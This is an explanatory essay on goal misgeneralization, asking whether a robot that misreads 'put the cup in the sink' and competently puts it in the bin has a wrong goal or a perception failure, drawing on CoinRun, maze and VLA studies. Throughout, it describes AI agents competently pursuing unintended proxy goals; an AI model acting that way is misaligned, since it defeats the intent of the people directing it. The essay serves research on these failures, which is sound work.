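# When an AI agent misreads its instruction: wrong goal or failed perception?

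## What happens inside an agent that misreads an instruction?

An instruction-following agent is an AI system that takes a request in ordinary language and acts on it, for instance by moving a robot arm. In many such agents, a goal encoder turns the instruction into an internal representation of what to achieve, called the goal code. A controller then uses the goal code and the camera images to choose movements. If the goal encoder misreads the instruction but the controller works well, the failure can plausibly be called either a wrong goal or failed perception, and AI safety researchers draw different conclusions from each.

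Suppose someone tells a kitchen robot to "put the cup in the sink", but its goal encoder returns the code for "put the cup in the bin". The arm picks up the cup, steers around the kettle and places the cup neatly in the bin. The intended goal (what the person wanted done) was a cup in the sink, but the encoded goal (the outcome the code stands for) was a cup in the bin.

Viewed as a whole, the robot competently pursued a goal that nobody had given it, since it was able to reach the sink but went to the bin instead. On this description the event is goal misgeneralization, which *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) informally characterises as robust capabilities combined with an undesired goal. Another description considers the robot's parts separately. The controller did what its input called for, but the goal encoder misinterpreted the sentence, much as a speech recogniser gets a word wrong. On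 this description the event is a perception failure, which is a capability failure (an inability to do a task in new situations) of the part that interprets an input.

System-level attribution treats a failure as a property of the whole robot, encoder and controller together. Module-level attribution treats it as a property of one part and judges the other parts by the inputs they received. The choice between them is tied to the agent boundary, the line that separates the agent from its surroundings. If that line encloses only the controller, the goal encoder is part of the surroundings, as the camera is.

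Whether an error is labeled a wrong goal or a failed perception matters because people use the label to judge the risk and choose a repair. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) argues that an agent that capably pursues a wrong goal can reach arbitrarily bad states, while an incapable agent risks only accidents. The repairs differ too. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) considers an agent that plans with one model that predicts the outcomes of its actions and another that scores them. Better predictions would probably make the agent bungle less, but if the scoring is biased, they can also make it more effective at the wrong thing, just as a more dexterous arm would only get the cup into the bin faster.

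Real robots fail this way. In *When Instructions Retrieve Trajectories*, Chen, Hou and colleagues (2026) asked a fine-tuned version of π0.5, a robot model from Physical Intelligence, to put a plate on a cabinet. The familiar task was to put a bowl there, and the robot could place the bowl instead, grasping it cleanly and following a path much like the ones in its training data.

### The encoder, the controller and the code between them

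A policy is a rule for choosing actions from observations. An instruction-conditioned policy is a learned one that takes an instruction as a further input. Write x for the instruction, o for the observation and a for the action, and the policy is a probability distribution π(a | o, x). With a separate goal encoder E, it breaks into two steps:

z = E(x), then a drawn from π(a | o, z)

where z is the goal code. Robot researchers use this split under various letters; Myers, He and colleagues (2023), in *Goal Representations for Instruction Following*, write f for the encoder.

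The controller never receives x. If E returns the same z for the sink sentence as for the bin sentence, then every movement has the same probability under both sentences, in every kitchen. Better motor skill cannot restore a difference that is missing from z. Someone who watched only the controller could not tell a misread request for the sink from a correctly read request for the bin. Those who attribute the error to a module can use this fact to rule out the controller, while those who attribute it to the whole system can use it to show that the robot behaves, on this request, exactly like a robot whose goal is the bin.

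Some goal codes are readable. *Language-Conditioned Goal Generation* (Colas, Akakzia and colleagues, 2020) describes an agent that controls a simulated arm facing three coloured blocks. Its goal code has nine yes-or-no entries. Three show which pairs of blocks are close together, and six show which block is above which. (The encoder also receives the current arrangement of the blocks, so E(x) is a simplification.) Most goal codes, though, are long lists of numbers with no key. Finding out what such a code stands for means feeding it to the controller and watching the arm, which is why the encoded goal is defined by behaviour.

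### Training, reward and distribution shift

The encoder and controller are usually neural networks, whose behaviour depends on a very large number of parameters set by training. In imitation learning, people steer the robot through tasks. Each training example holds an observation, an instruction and the action the person took, and training adjusts the parameters to make that action more probable. In reinforcement learning, the agent acts by itself and receives a reward, a number that scores how well it did, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more frequent.

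When a task is given as a sentence, computing the reward requires interpreting that sentence to judge whether the outcome satisfies it, as Bahdanau, Hill and colleagues (2018) pointed out in *Learning to Understand Goal Specifications by Modelling Reward*. Many arrangements satisfy their example, "build an L-like shape from red blocks", so they trained a reward model to recognise finished arrangements while the policy learned to produce them. If a reward model like that misreads sentences, the agent learns from wrong feedback. The kitchen robot's feedback in training was correct, so its problem is different.

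Correct feedback constrains behaviour only in the situations it covers. A distribution shift is a difference between the situations a system trained on and those it meets in use. Suppose the kitchen demonstrations showed cups going into the bin and plates going into the sink, but never a cup going into the sink. The request to put a cup in the sink then combines familiar words in an unfamiliar way, and training would not have penalised an encoder that interprets every sentence about cups as an instruction to use the bin.

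### Three designs

The simplest design freezes an existing language encoder, so that robot training cannot change it, and trains only the controller. *BC-Z* (Jang, Irpan and colleagues, 2022) uses this design with a multilingual sentence encoder that turns each command into 512 numbers. The controller learned from 25,877 demonstrations of 100 tasks, and the robot succeeded 32% of the time on 29 tasks that were not in the training data.

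They also tested which half limited the robot's performance. On training tasks, they replaced the sentence code with an arbitrary task identifier, which leaves no language to misread. The robot succeeded 42% of the time with the identifier and 40% with language. Jang and colleagues concluded that the controller limited success more than the language half did, even on new commands. This is convincing for trained commands but an extrapolation for new ones, because a task without demonstrations has no trained identifier to compare against. The arm's behaviour does support their conclusion, since it usually moved towards the right object and then failed in the last centimetre.

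*FRAM* (2026) and *JEPA Dots* (2026) both still use a frozen encoder to steer a robot. *JEPA Dots* adds a small trained layer directly after the encoder, and it is not obvious whether that layer belongs to the encoder or the controller. A more basic difficulty is that a frozen encoder learned from text, so its codes acquire a meaning for the arm only when the controller trains on them. If the code for a new sentence lands close to the bin code, one can attribute the error to the encoder for putting it there or to the controller for treating neighbouring codes alike.

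Lynch and Sermanet (2020), in *Language Conditioned Imitation Learning over Unstructured Data*, trained an agent's encoders and controller together on a single imitation objective. The agent works at a simulated tabletop and has one encoder for typed instructions and another for goal images, which are pictures of the desired end state. Because both encoders feed the same controller through a shared space of codes, the agent could learn most of its motor control from goal images, with language attached to less than 1% of the data. Each code comes to mean whatever helps encoder and controller, as a pair, predict the demonstrated actions, since nobody specifies its meaning.

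Myers and colleagues first trained their encoders to give similar codes to an instruction and to the change between the start and end images of a matching demonstration. They then trained the controller, once with the encoders frozen and once jointly with the encoders, and found no significant difference. This result is weaker evidence about language than it seems, because the joint version kept the language encoder frozen and let only the image encoder change.

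The remaining design has no marked place where a goal code passes from one part to another. Most vision-language-action models (VLAs) have this design. They are robot policies that map camera images and an instruction to movements, and they are built on a vision-language model, a network already trained on images and text. *OpenVLA* (2024) describes a clear example. The system converts patches of the camera image into the same format as words and passes them, with the instruction, through a language model of seven billion parameters. It divides each of seven dimensions of movement into 256 steps and replaces the 256 least-used entries in the model's vocabulary with those steps, so the network outputs movements the same way it outputs text. The whole system can still be written as π(a | o, x), but no layer is labeled z.

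Newer VLAs complicate this a little. *S²-VLA* (2026) distinguishes models that emit actions as text-like units from models that use a separate action network. The π0 family is in the second group, and *One Policy for 100 Household Tasks* (2026) notes that π0.5 is still widely used as a base for fine-tuning more than a year after its release. But the action network in these models doesn't receive a cleanly separate goal code. In the successor model presented in *π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026), it draws on all the internal activations of the vision-language model, where image and instruction have already mixed.

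π0.7 also has something closer to a readable goal code further upstream. One component can write out the next subtask ("open the fridge door"), and another can generate a picture of how the scene should soon look. If that picture showed a cup in the bin, a person could spot the error before the arm moved. The original instruction stays in the prompt too, however, so the picture is not the controller's only source about the task. Readable codes also turn up where a general language model directs the robot. *One Policy for 100 Household Tasks* hands 14 tasks to an agent based on GPT-6 Astra, and the same paper describes language models that choose among learned skills or direct a low-level policy.

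### Three events that put the cup in the bin

Three different events can leave a cup in the bin, so finding it there does not prove that the goal encoder returned the code for the bin.

In the running example, the encoder returns a *wrong code*, one that is valid and meaningful to the controller but doesn't match what the person asked for. Myers and colleagues saw this kind of behaviour in the methods they compared with their own, where the robot reached for the wrong object, put things in the wrong place or drifted into a different task.

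The encoder can also return a *meaningless code*, one that corresponds to nothing the controller can bring about. The codes of Colas and colleagues have nine yes-or-no entries, which allow 512 codes, but the arm can reach only 35 arrangements. A code that puts red above green and green above red, for example, describes no possible arrangement. Across five tests, 90 to 95% of the goals their encoder generated fitted the instruction. A miss could be either a reachable arrangement that nobody requested or an impossible one. *Rejecting Hallucinated State Targets during Planning* (Zhao, Sylvain and colleagues, 2024) studies impossible targets in planning agents and adds an evaluator that learns to reject them.

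A neural network controller outputs a command for any code it receives, even a meaningless one. The arm may stall, or it may fall into a habitual motion that happens to end at the bin. He and Myers (2023), in *Goal representations for instruction following*, report that policies that failed to understand an instruction either attempted another task or did nothing useful, and they classify both separately from failures to grasp or release an object. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) links impossible targets to goal misgeneralization because the target itself is invalid. That label seems too broad for the kitchen robot, because if the code stood for nothing, the robot had no encoded goal to pursue competently, however tidy the result.

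The last possibility is an *ignored code*. Here the encoder may have returned a perfectly good code for the sink, and the controller's actions simply do not depend on it. The test in *LIBERO-PRO* (2025) is blunt: replace "pick up the salad dressing and place it in the basket" with a random string of letters, and the arm makes nearly the same movement. *When Vision Overrides Language* (2026) explains such behaviour with Bayes' rule. In the notation above,

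P(a | o, x) ∝ P(a | o) × P(x | a, o)

The first factor is how strongly the scene alone points to an action, and the second is how well the instruction fits that action. If every training scene of a certain kind led to the same action, the first factor can outweigh the second.

Training data often let a model succeed while ignoring its instructions. *LangForce* (2026) reports that a model trained without any instructions succeeded on 44.6% of trials across 24 simulated tasks, against 47.8% for one trained with them. The second model could therefore have ignored its instructions and done almost as well, though the result doesn't show that it did. Ai and colleagues built a test that a robot would fail if it ignored its instructions. They asked it to put the dishes in the trash and the trash in the dish bin, the opposite of everything in its data. π0.7 did much better than its predecessors. When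 they asked it to move food from the microwave to the fridge, again the reverse of its training, the generated goal pictures were critical to success.

Behaviour alone often doesn't show which of these events occurred. Chen and colleagues labelled 381 trials in which they had altered the instruction or the scene. π0.5 repeated the original task in 52% of them, carried out some other task from its training in 15%, and moved incoherently in only 4%. The switches to another task are evidence against the idea that it simply ignored the instruction. The repeats are harder to interpret, because the network may have acted on the scene alone or may have matched a new sentence to the nearest familiar one, which would be a wrong code.

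Some failures fit none of the three descriptions. *Seeing Is Not Reaching* (2026) distinguishes two kinds of shortcut. In a scene shortcut, the arm goes to the same location even when the instruction changes. In an instruction shortcut, the arm goes to where the requested object was during training, even when someone has moved it. π0.5 mostly takes the instruction shortcut. Its internal attention to the object's name follows the object to its new position, but the arm still reaches for the old position. Blocking separate routes through the network showed that the correct location does influence the movement, but a direct route from the instruction to the action overrides it. The arm therefore goes to the wrong place even though the network has picked out the right object and depends on the instruction throughout.

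## Do the published definitions count a misreading as goal misgeneralization?

Later papers usually cite two definitions of goal misgeneralization. The kitchen robot meets the definition in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, by Langosco, Koch and colleagues, if the whole robot counts as the agent. It meets the definition in *Goal Misgeneralization*, by Shah, Varma and colleagues, only if a little extra training would teach the encoder to distinguish a request for the sink from a request for the bin. Both definitions are based on behaviour, and neither mentions which part of the agent made the mistake.

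### Agents and devices

Langosco and colleagues define goal misgeneralization for reinforcement learning, where a reward function R scores each step an agent takes. It occurs if the agent gets low reward in a changed environment because it still acts capably but appears to optimise a different reward function, R′. They call R the intended objective and R′ the behavioural objective. For the kitchen robot, R would reward a cup in the sink and R′ a cup in the bin.

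They tested whether a system appears to optimise anything by using a method from *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018), which compares two ways of describing the same system. A device description lists what the system does for each input. An agent description names a goal and predicts that the system will do whatever achieves it. A falling stone is easier to describe as a device, because someone who says that it wants to reach the ground still has to explain its parabolic path. A strong Go program is easier to describe as an agent, because "it wants to win" is much shorter than a list of its network's weights.

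Call a sequence of states and actions a trajectory, τ. The method gives it two probabilities:

p_agt(τ) = Σ_R p(τ | R) η(R)

p_dev(τ) = Σ_d p(τ | d) η(d)

The agent mixture, p_agt, is a weighted average over possible goals. For each reward function R on a list, it takes the probability of the trajectory if the system were pursuing R and weights it by η(R), the plausibility of that goal before anyone watched the system. The device mixture, p_dev, averages in the same way over possible tables of reactions, d. The averaging matters because anyone can find a goal or table that fits a trajectory after seeing it. A mixture scores well only if the goals or tables that predicted the trajectory had a reasonable share of the weight beforehand.

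A policy undergoes goal misgeneralization if its test reward is low and p_agt is greater than p_dev, on average, for the trajectories it produces.

Langosco and colleagues tried this out on a grid of 20 by 20 squares. Each possible goal was a single square, and the agent descriptions allowed for some random missteps. The devices could react only to the kind of square in front of them. The researchers scripted four kinds of path:

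| Scripted path | −log p_agt | −log p_dev | Probability of being an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest route to the goal in its usual place | 5.7 | 20.8 | 0.9999 |
| Shortest route to the usual place after the goal has moved (goal misgeneralization) | 14.1 | 30 | 0.9999 |
| Random steps from an unfamiliar start (capability failure) | 72 | 69 | 0.0674 |
| Shortest route to the goal, wherever it is | 10.5 | 30.5 | 0.9999 |

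Lower numbers in the middle columns mean a better explanation. The misgeneralizing path looks as much like an agent's as the two successful paths do, so only its low reward shows that it failed. The random path imitates a policy that memorised one route and fails anywhere else. Both mixtures explain it badly, the agent mixture slightly more so.

This shows that the formula separates clear-cut cases. It is weaker evidence about trained networks, because none of these paths came from one. Langosco and colleagues concede that a useful prior over goals is hard to define and that the computation quickly becomes intractable in large environments.

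A rough version of the calculation is still possible for the kitchen robot if we treat everything from the instruction to the motors as one system. Suppose the arm makes ten moves after lifting the cup, each move has four options of which one is best, and the bin is in the opposite direction from the sink. Under the formula that Orseau and colleagues use for imperfect agents, the goal "cup in the bin" explains those ten moves 3¹⁰ (59,049) times better than the goal "cup in the sink". A table of simple reactions would probably explain the detour around the kettle poorly. The reward is zero and the path looks goal-directed, so this is goal misgeneralization.

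The formula uses only the trajectory, so the result would be the same if the encoder had returned the right code and the controller had not used it. It would also be the same if a meaningless code had triggered a habitual motion that ended at the bin, as long as the motion looked purposeful.

Anyone using the method must also decide in advance what the system is. Orseau and colleagues assume "a clearly identified system" with given inputs and outputs, and describe the resulting probability as subjective because it depends on the observer's prior knowledge. Assuming a clearly identified system is harmless for a triangle moving around a grid, but more of a problem for a robot with a separate goal encoder, or for the game-playing agent that Langosco and colleagues trained, in which two components turned out to have learned different goals.

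### The coin and the gem

That agent played CoinRun, a platform game in which the player runs past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right end of the level. When the researchers placed it at random, the agent generally ignored it and ran skilfully to the end. The researchers could not have seen this very clearly from its score alone, because a player who ignores the coin often bumps into it anyway. *CoinRun* (2023), a later paper on the same problem, reports that a standard agent got the coin in 59.13% of test levels and a baseline agent in 55.50%. Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment with an invisible coin and found that the agent earned almost the same reward as with a visible one.

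Placing the coin at random in 2% of training levels greatly reduced the problem, but that figure seems to be specific to the game. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) varied the share of training levels that separated the intended goal from a proxy (a different goal that usually calls for the same behaviour). With standard training in three small maze games, misgeneralization persisted until the share reached about 10% in two games and about 1% in the third.

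They also proved a result that explains why training can fail when the two goals call for different behavior in only a small share of levels. If rewards range from 0 to 1 and that share is α, a policy that always pursues the proxy loses at most α on average, because it loses nothing on the other levels. If training accepts any policy within ε of the best possible score, it can accept this one whenever α is no greater than ε. For the kitchen robot, this means that a few training requests to put cups in the sink may not be enough to correct the encoder.

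*The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) applies a formal test of whether the CoinRun agent intended to get the coin, which checks whether the agent would behave differently if getting the coin were already guaranteed. The standard agent would still run to the end of the level, so by this test it never intended to get the coin. An agent trained with coins in varied positions does change its behaviour, so it passes. A similar test in the kitchen would be to put the cup in the bin before the arm moves. If the robot then does nothing, that is some evidence that its behaviour was aimed at getting the cup into the bin and wasn't just a habitual movement.

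In another experiment, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line placed at random in a maze, so the agent had no familiar location to fall back on. They then tested it in mazes that contained a yellow gem and a red line. It went for the gem 89% of the time (n = 102, excluding cases where the red line was in the way). The paper counts this as goal misgeneralization if the designer wanted the agent to pursue lines. But the agent could also be pursuing the right thing and mistaking the gem for it because it recognises it by the wrong feature.

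Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023) investigated this in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* by training more than 1,000 agents. They noticed that the original game shrinks each image before the agent receives it, which made lines invisible about half the time but gems only about a fifth of the time. Some of the apparent preference for gems could therefore have been an inability to see lines. The researchers built a simpler maze where both objects were always visible, and agents still preferred the gem to the red line.

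When the researchers changed the line from red to green, many agents preferred it to the gem, though others still chose the gem. The researchers attribute this to the agent receiving an image as separate red, green and blue channels, in which yellow is a mixture of red and green. An agent will follow a green line if it learned to find the yellow line through the green channel, but not if it learned to do so through the red channel. Which channel it uses depends partly on the random seed, a number that sets the network's starting weights and the training levels. Agents' choices between green and red lines accounted for about 56% of the variation in their choices between gems and red lines. The researchers had expected a stronger relationship, so the colour channel probably explains most of the agents' preference but not all of it.

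The gem-seeking agent recognises its target by the wrong feature, but it's hard to see what "the right goal" would refer to if we said it still had one. Nobody told the agent to find a line, and nothing in these experiments suggests that it has a record of the target apart from whatever sets off its detector. "It pursues yellow things" and "it detects its target by colour" therefore seem to describe the same fact.

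A different maze agent shows what evidence could distinguish a wrong goal from failed perception. Langosco and colleagues trained it with cheese that was always in the top right corner, and it often goes to that corner when the cheese is elsewhere. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023) identifies channels in the agent's network that track the cheese's location, so a failure to recognise the cheese is a poor explanation for the agent going to the corner.

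The kitchen robot is closer to the gem case in one way, because its mistake comes from how it processes an input. But the person said "sink", and that instruction gives a standard for what the robot should have understood. The maze agent had no such standard.

Langosco and colleagues don't distinguish a wrong goal from failed perception. Their introduction includes, as an example of goal misgeneralization, an agent that "might not recognize the coin" when someone moves it. They also say that capabilities roughly correspond to understanding how the environment works, and goals to understanding the reward function. By that account, a robot that mistakes "sink" for "bin" has misunderstood what earns reward, so its misreading counts as a goal failure even though it is a failure of understanding.

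### Tuning and the anti-expert

The definition by Shah and colleagues covers any learning system, with or without rewards, and rests on two ideas. A model's behaviour is *consistent with a goal* if, without any adjustment, one can view it as performing that task well. A model is *capable* of a task if people can quickly tune it to perform the task well, relative to training a model from scratch. Tuning could mean rewording a prompt or fine-tuning on a small amount of data. Goal misgeneralization occurs if, in the test setting, three things hold:

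- the model's behaviour is not consistent with the intended goal;
- its behaviour is consistent with some other goal;
- the model is capable of achieving the intended goal.

Shah and colleagues added the capability condition because they would call an agent's failure a capability failure if the agent could not have pursued the intended goal. Langosco and colleagues have no equivalent condition. Neither definition requires the model to contain an internal representation of a goal.

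Their main example is an agent in a simulated 3D world that must visit coloured spheres in the correct order without being told the order. During training, a partner bot often visits the spheres correctly, and the agent learns to follow it. The researchers then replaced the partner with an "anti-expert" that visits the spheres in a wrong order. The agent kept following, steering skilfully around obstacles but incurring repeated penalties. It did far worse than a random policy, even though it observes its past rewards and could have noticed the problem. Shah and colleagues call this goal misgeneralization. When they flipped the agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map, which they call a capability failure.

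The definition could count distorted perception as goal misgeneralization if the agent's behaviour stayed coherent but was directed at a different target, as happens in the kitchen. The flipped view counts as a capability failure because the agent's behaviour became incoherent.

An appendix to the paper also applies the term to systems that only perceive. One image classifier learned to tell wolves from huskies by looking for snow, because every wolf in its training photographs stood in snow. Another was more likely to call a skin lesion malignant if there was a ruler in the photograph. Shah and colleagues suggest interpreting these classifiers as having the goals of detecting snow and detecting rulers.

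On that reading, the kitchen robot's goal encoder could by itself count as a case of goal misgeneralization, with the "goal" of sorting sentences by the object they mention and ignoring the destination. I think this stretches the word "goal" too far to be useful, because saying that a classifier "has the goal of detecting snow" adds nothing to saying that it "uses snow as a cue".

Whether the whole robot meets the capability condition depends on what the encoder has already learned. Shah and colleagues give a toy example of an assistant that chooses flights by weighing three features: cost, number of stops and whether any flight is at night. They assume that quick tuning means changing the three weights. The assistant is then capable of choosing the most expensive flight, which takes only a change of weights, but not the trip with the fewest daytime flights, which would require a feature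 it doesn't have.

The same test divides the kitchen robot's error into two cases, although the cup ends up in the bin in both. If the encoder's inner layers still distinguish "cup in the sink" from "cup in the bin", and only its last layer gives both sentences the same code, a few demonstrations might be enough to teach the robot to tell them apart. If so, the error counts as goal misgeneralization. If the encoder has lost the difference altogether, it would need a large amount of data to learn a new feature that separates the sentences. The robot then isn't capable of the intended task, and the error is a capability failure.

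The definition sets no threshold for "quickly". Tuning on five demonstrations would surely count and retraining the encoder on millions of sentences would not, but there is no obvious cutoff between them. Shah and colleagues describe their account of capability as provisional and call the question of what counts as quick tuning "thorny".

The task itself is also ambiguous. Suppose the robot puts the cup in the sink when someone says "put the cup in the basin". Rewording a prompt is a permitted kind of tuning, so the robot is capable of putting cups in the sink. But if the task is to respond correctly to the original sentence, success with a different sentence is little evidence that the robot can do it. This broader reading seems closer to what the person wanted, because people expect an instruction-following robot to follow the instruction they gave.

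*Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021), from which Shah and colleagues adapted their notion of capability, proposes a more explicit test for when a model is "intent misaligned". The model must output B when the user would prefer A, and it must be capable both of outputting A and of distinguishing situations where the user wants A from situations where the user wants B. Shah and colleagues do not state the last condition separately. That condition matters most for a misread instruction, since the arm can reach the sink and the only doubt is whether the robot can tell when someone wants it to.

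### One request or many

Over a full day, the robot puts plates in the sink and bowls on the shelf when people ask. The goal of putting a cup in the bin doesn't explain those actions, though an observer who saw only the failed request would say that was the robot's goal.

The earlier calculation extends to this case. Suppose an agent carries out ten requests of ten moves each, with four options per move and one best option, and its encoder misreads one request. The goal "do what the person asked" accounts for 90 of the 100 moves, while "do whatever the encoder returns" accounts for all of them. Under the formula from Orseau and colleagues, the second goal explains the record about 10¹⁸ times better, because an agent that otherwise never slips is very unlikely to make ten wrong moves at random. A prior could outweigh this only if it favoured "do what the person asked" by more than that factor.

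Orseau and colleagues also allow for agents that change goals partway through. An observer could then describe the robot as having a new goal for each request, nine correct and one wrong. This description keeps "cup in the bin" as a goal but leaves the instructions out of the explanation.

The goal "do whatever the encoder returns" fits the pattern in the examples from Shah and colleagues, where the intended goal and the misgeneralized goal both match the agent's behaviour in training, but only the misgeneralized goal matches it afterwards. But it's an odd candidate for a wrong goal, because a robot that never misread a sentence would have the same one. This description treats the robot's goal as constant and places the error in what the encoder returned, which is very close to calling it a perception failure.

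### Disagreement about the word

More recent work has not settled on one usage. In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) define goal misgeneralization as occurring when an agent acts optimally for the training objective during training, but in new situations acts optimally for a different objective and does very badly on the original one. No real robot arm acts optimally, but the kitchen robot roughly fits this definition, which has no tuning condition that would exclude it. Elsewhere in the paper, to define honesty, they assume that the agent is not mistaken about what it observes and that questions have an unambiguous meaning in a shared language. Those assumptions are reasonable for that purpose, but they exclude an agent that misreads a question.

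The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes goal misgeneralization more loosely, as a model drawing incorrect general lessons from its training data, and gives the coin as its example. An encoder that learned to send every cup to the bin would fit this description. *Post-Training on Office Work Improves Software Engineering* (2026) instead classifies a similar error as a capability failure. It lists "goal formation" among four capabilities of AI agents that use software tools, and says that this capability breaks down when a model turns a task into the wrong local target.

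In *Misgeneralization as a misnomer*, the AI safety researcher Nate Soares objects to the term because it mixes two problems. An AI might pursue a concept of happiness that matches ours in training but diverges later. Or it might never have pursued happiness at all, only a mixture of other goals that happened to make people happy during training. Soares thinks "misgeneralization" fits the second problem especially badly. Primates that invented condoms did not misgeneralize a concept of genetic fitness, because no such concept guided them. He worries that people who treat the two problems as one will dismiss both as a "skill issue" that smarter AI will fix, when the hard part is getting an AI to care about what it understands.

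In the first reply, Steven Byrnes takes "generalization" as a neutral term for an agent being trained in some situations and then acting in others. He says the "mis" reflects the programmer's standard, as when a programmer says "my software did the wrong thing". Another commenter thought the term still suggested one natural, correct way to generalize, and proposed "malgeneralization" instead. A third defended the existing term, arguing that it refers to a goal an observer ascribes to the system to predict its behaviour, whatever its inner goal may be.

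Byrnes's reading fits both definitions, and it makes the term easy to apply to the kitchen robot, whose behaviour was wrong by the standard of the person who gave the instruction. But Soares's worry applies here in reverse. If the controller carries out whatever code it receives, a misread instruction is a skill issue, and with a better encoder the robot would have put the cup in the sink.

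## How does moving the agent's boundary change the verdict?

Suppose a robot receives 100 instructions. Its goal encoder reads 80 of them correctly and returns a wrong but valid code for the other 20, such as the code for the bin when the person said "sink". The controller achieves 90% of the goals it receives, whether or not the code was right. That makes 72 intended outcomes (90% of 80), 18 competent but unwanted ones (90% of 20) and 10 fumbles, in which the arm drops the object or misses its target. Eight of the fumbles follow a correct reading and two follow a misreading.

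Both published definitions of goal misgeneralization apply to "a policy" or "a model" and don't specify which parts belong to it. There are at least four reasonable places to draw the line, and the same 100 episodes add up differently for each:

| What counts as the agent | Achieves its goal | Competently pursues a wrong goal | Fails in some other way |
|---|---|---|---|
| The controller alone | 90 | 0 | 10 |
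| The encoder and controller together | 72 | 18 | 10 |
| Only the parts that training changed (here with a frozen encoder) | 90 | 0 | 10 |
| The robot with its training process | 72 | 0 | 28 |

### Four boundaries, 100 episodes

If the controller alone is the agent, its instruction is the code it receives from the encoder. The controller achieves the encoded goal in 90 episodes, including 18 in which the encoder misread the sentence, and fails in the other 10. It never pursues a wrong goal. The encoder's 20 misreadings then count separately, as perception failures. The total is 28 failed episodes rather than 30 because both the encoder and the controller failed in two of them.

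This verdict depends on changing the standard of success along with the boundary. Suppose we draw the boundary around the controller but still judge it by what the person wanted. In the 18 unwanted episodes, the controller's behaviour doesn't fit the intended goal, it does fit another goal, and the controller could achieve the intended one if it received the right code. Those are the three conditions that Shah and colleagues set, so the controller would count as misgeneralizing its goal even though it did exactly what its input specified. That seems unfair, like blaming a courier for a wrong address on the parcel. Anyone choosing a boundary therefore has to decide both which parts to judge and what standard to judge them by.

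For the encoder and controller together, the input is the sentence and the standard is the person's wish. Now 72 episodes are successes, and the 18 competent but unwanted outcomes are candidates for goal misgeneralization. They make up 64% of the 28 failures. (Under the definition by Shah and colleagues they qualify only if a little tuning would teach the encoder the difference.)

Another option is to count as the agent only the parts that robot training changed. The reasoning is that goal misgeneralization is a fault in what a system learned from correct feedback, and a frozen part learned nothing from that feedback. In a robot like BC-Z, whose language encoder stays frozen, the encoder is outside the agent, so the counts match those for the controller alone. If the encoder learns together with the controller, as in the agent that Lynch and Sermanet built, it is inside the agent, and 18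 episodes count as competent pursuit of a wrong goal. Two robots could therefore make identical movements in all 100 episodes and get different verdicts because their builders trained them differently.

This boundary can also divide the misreadings. Say a robot has a frozen encoder followed by a small trained layer. For 10 of the 20 misread sentences, the frozen encoder returns the same numbers as it does for some other sentence, so no later layer could tell the two sentences apart. For the other 10, the encoder returns different numbers, but the trained layer merges them. Robot training could have prevented only these 10 misreadings. The agent then achieves its goal in 81 episodes, competently pursues a wrong one in 9 and fumbles 10.

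Under this rule, unfreezing the encoder for one training step that barely changes its parameters would bring it inside the boundary and change the verdict on 18 episodes, even though every movement would stay the same. It is also unclear which training counts. A frozen language encoder was trained on text before the robot project began, so it would again fall inside the boundary if all earlier training counted.

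The widest boundary includes both the network and the training algorithm that adjusts its parameters. This larger system aims at good scores in training. If training continues through the 100 episodes with correct feedback, 72 of them score well and the algorithm can use the other 28 to correct the network. If training is already over, the algorithm produced a network that did well on its demonstrations, which happened not to include a cup going into the sink. Neither case fits the definitions of goal misgeneralization, which describe a gap between what training rewarded and what the resulting policy pursues. Someone who treats the training process and the policy as one agent can still see the misreading, but has to call it incomplete learning.

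### Reference frames

Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* that every judgement about agency involves choices of this kind. In their account, a system has agency only if it has a boundary that separates it from its surroundings, is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and adjusts its actions to suit that goal. An observer must make a choice before checking each of these four conditions, and Abel and colleagues call the four choices together a reference frame.

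Where the boundary falls can depend on the activity. In an example from the physicist Niels Bohr, a stick in someone's hand can count as part of the person or part of the surroundings. The other conditions are no easier to apply. A broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees perfectly fits the goal "set the room to 20 degrees", so an observer needs some principle for ruling out such goals. And a policy that maps each observation to an action is adaptive if the observer counts any change in its output as adaptation, but not if the observer treats it as one fixed rule that always gives the same output for the same input.

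The observer of the kitchen robot makes several of these choices at once, deciding whether the encoder is inside the agent's boundary, whether the person's wish or the code sets the goal, and whether a network with fixed parameters can adapt. Abel and colleagues offer a philosophical argument rather than a proof. They leave a formal definition of reference frames, and any principle for choosing between them, to later work.

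### What the boundary changes and what it leaves alone

*On Value Functions and the Agent-Environment Boundary* (Jiang, 2019) provides a mathematical treatment of the boundary. It begins with programs that learn to play Atari games. Programmers usually shrink the high-resolution screen before the network receives it. The shrinking can be treated as part of the game or as part of the player, and the program runs identically either way. But the optimal value function, which gives the most reward that any agent could expect from each situation, generally differs between the two, because the full screen can contain distinctions that are lost in the smaller one.

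Jiang's smallest example has two equally common situations, A and B, and only one possible action, which gives a reward of 1 in A and 0 in B. A program predicts a reward of 0.5 in both. If the agent's input distinguishes A from B, that prediction is wrong every time. If some step outside the agent merges A and B, the reward is equally likely to be 1 or 0, and 0.5 is exactly the right prediction. The program receives the same average reward in both cases, but a standard performance bound guarantees at least 0.5 when A and B are merged and only −0.5 when they are distinguished, which is uninformative because rewards are never negative.

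Moving the boundary can also change the optimal policy. Jiang takes a task that ends in a random reward, whose probability depends on the agent's earlier actions, and replaces the reward with one of two final states, each with a different winning action. An agent that can tell the states apart always wins, so its earlier actions don't matter. An agent that receives the same observation in both must pick one final action and use its earlier actions to make the matching state more likely. Jiang concludes that demonstrations from the better-informed agent can be completely useless to the other, because they are optimal for a different problem.

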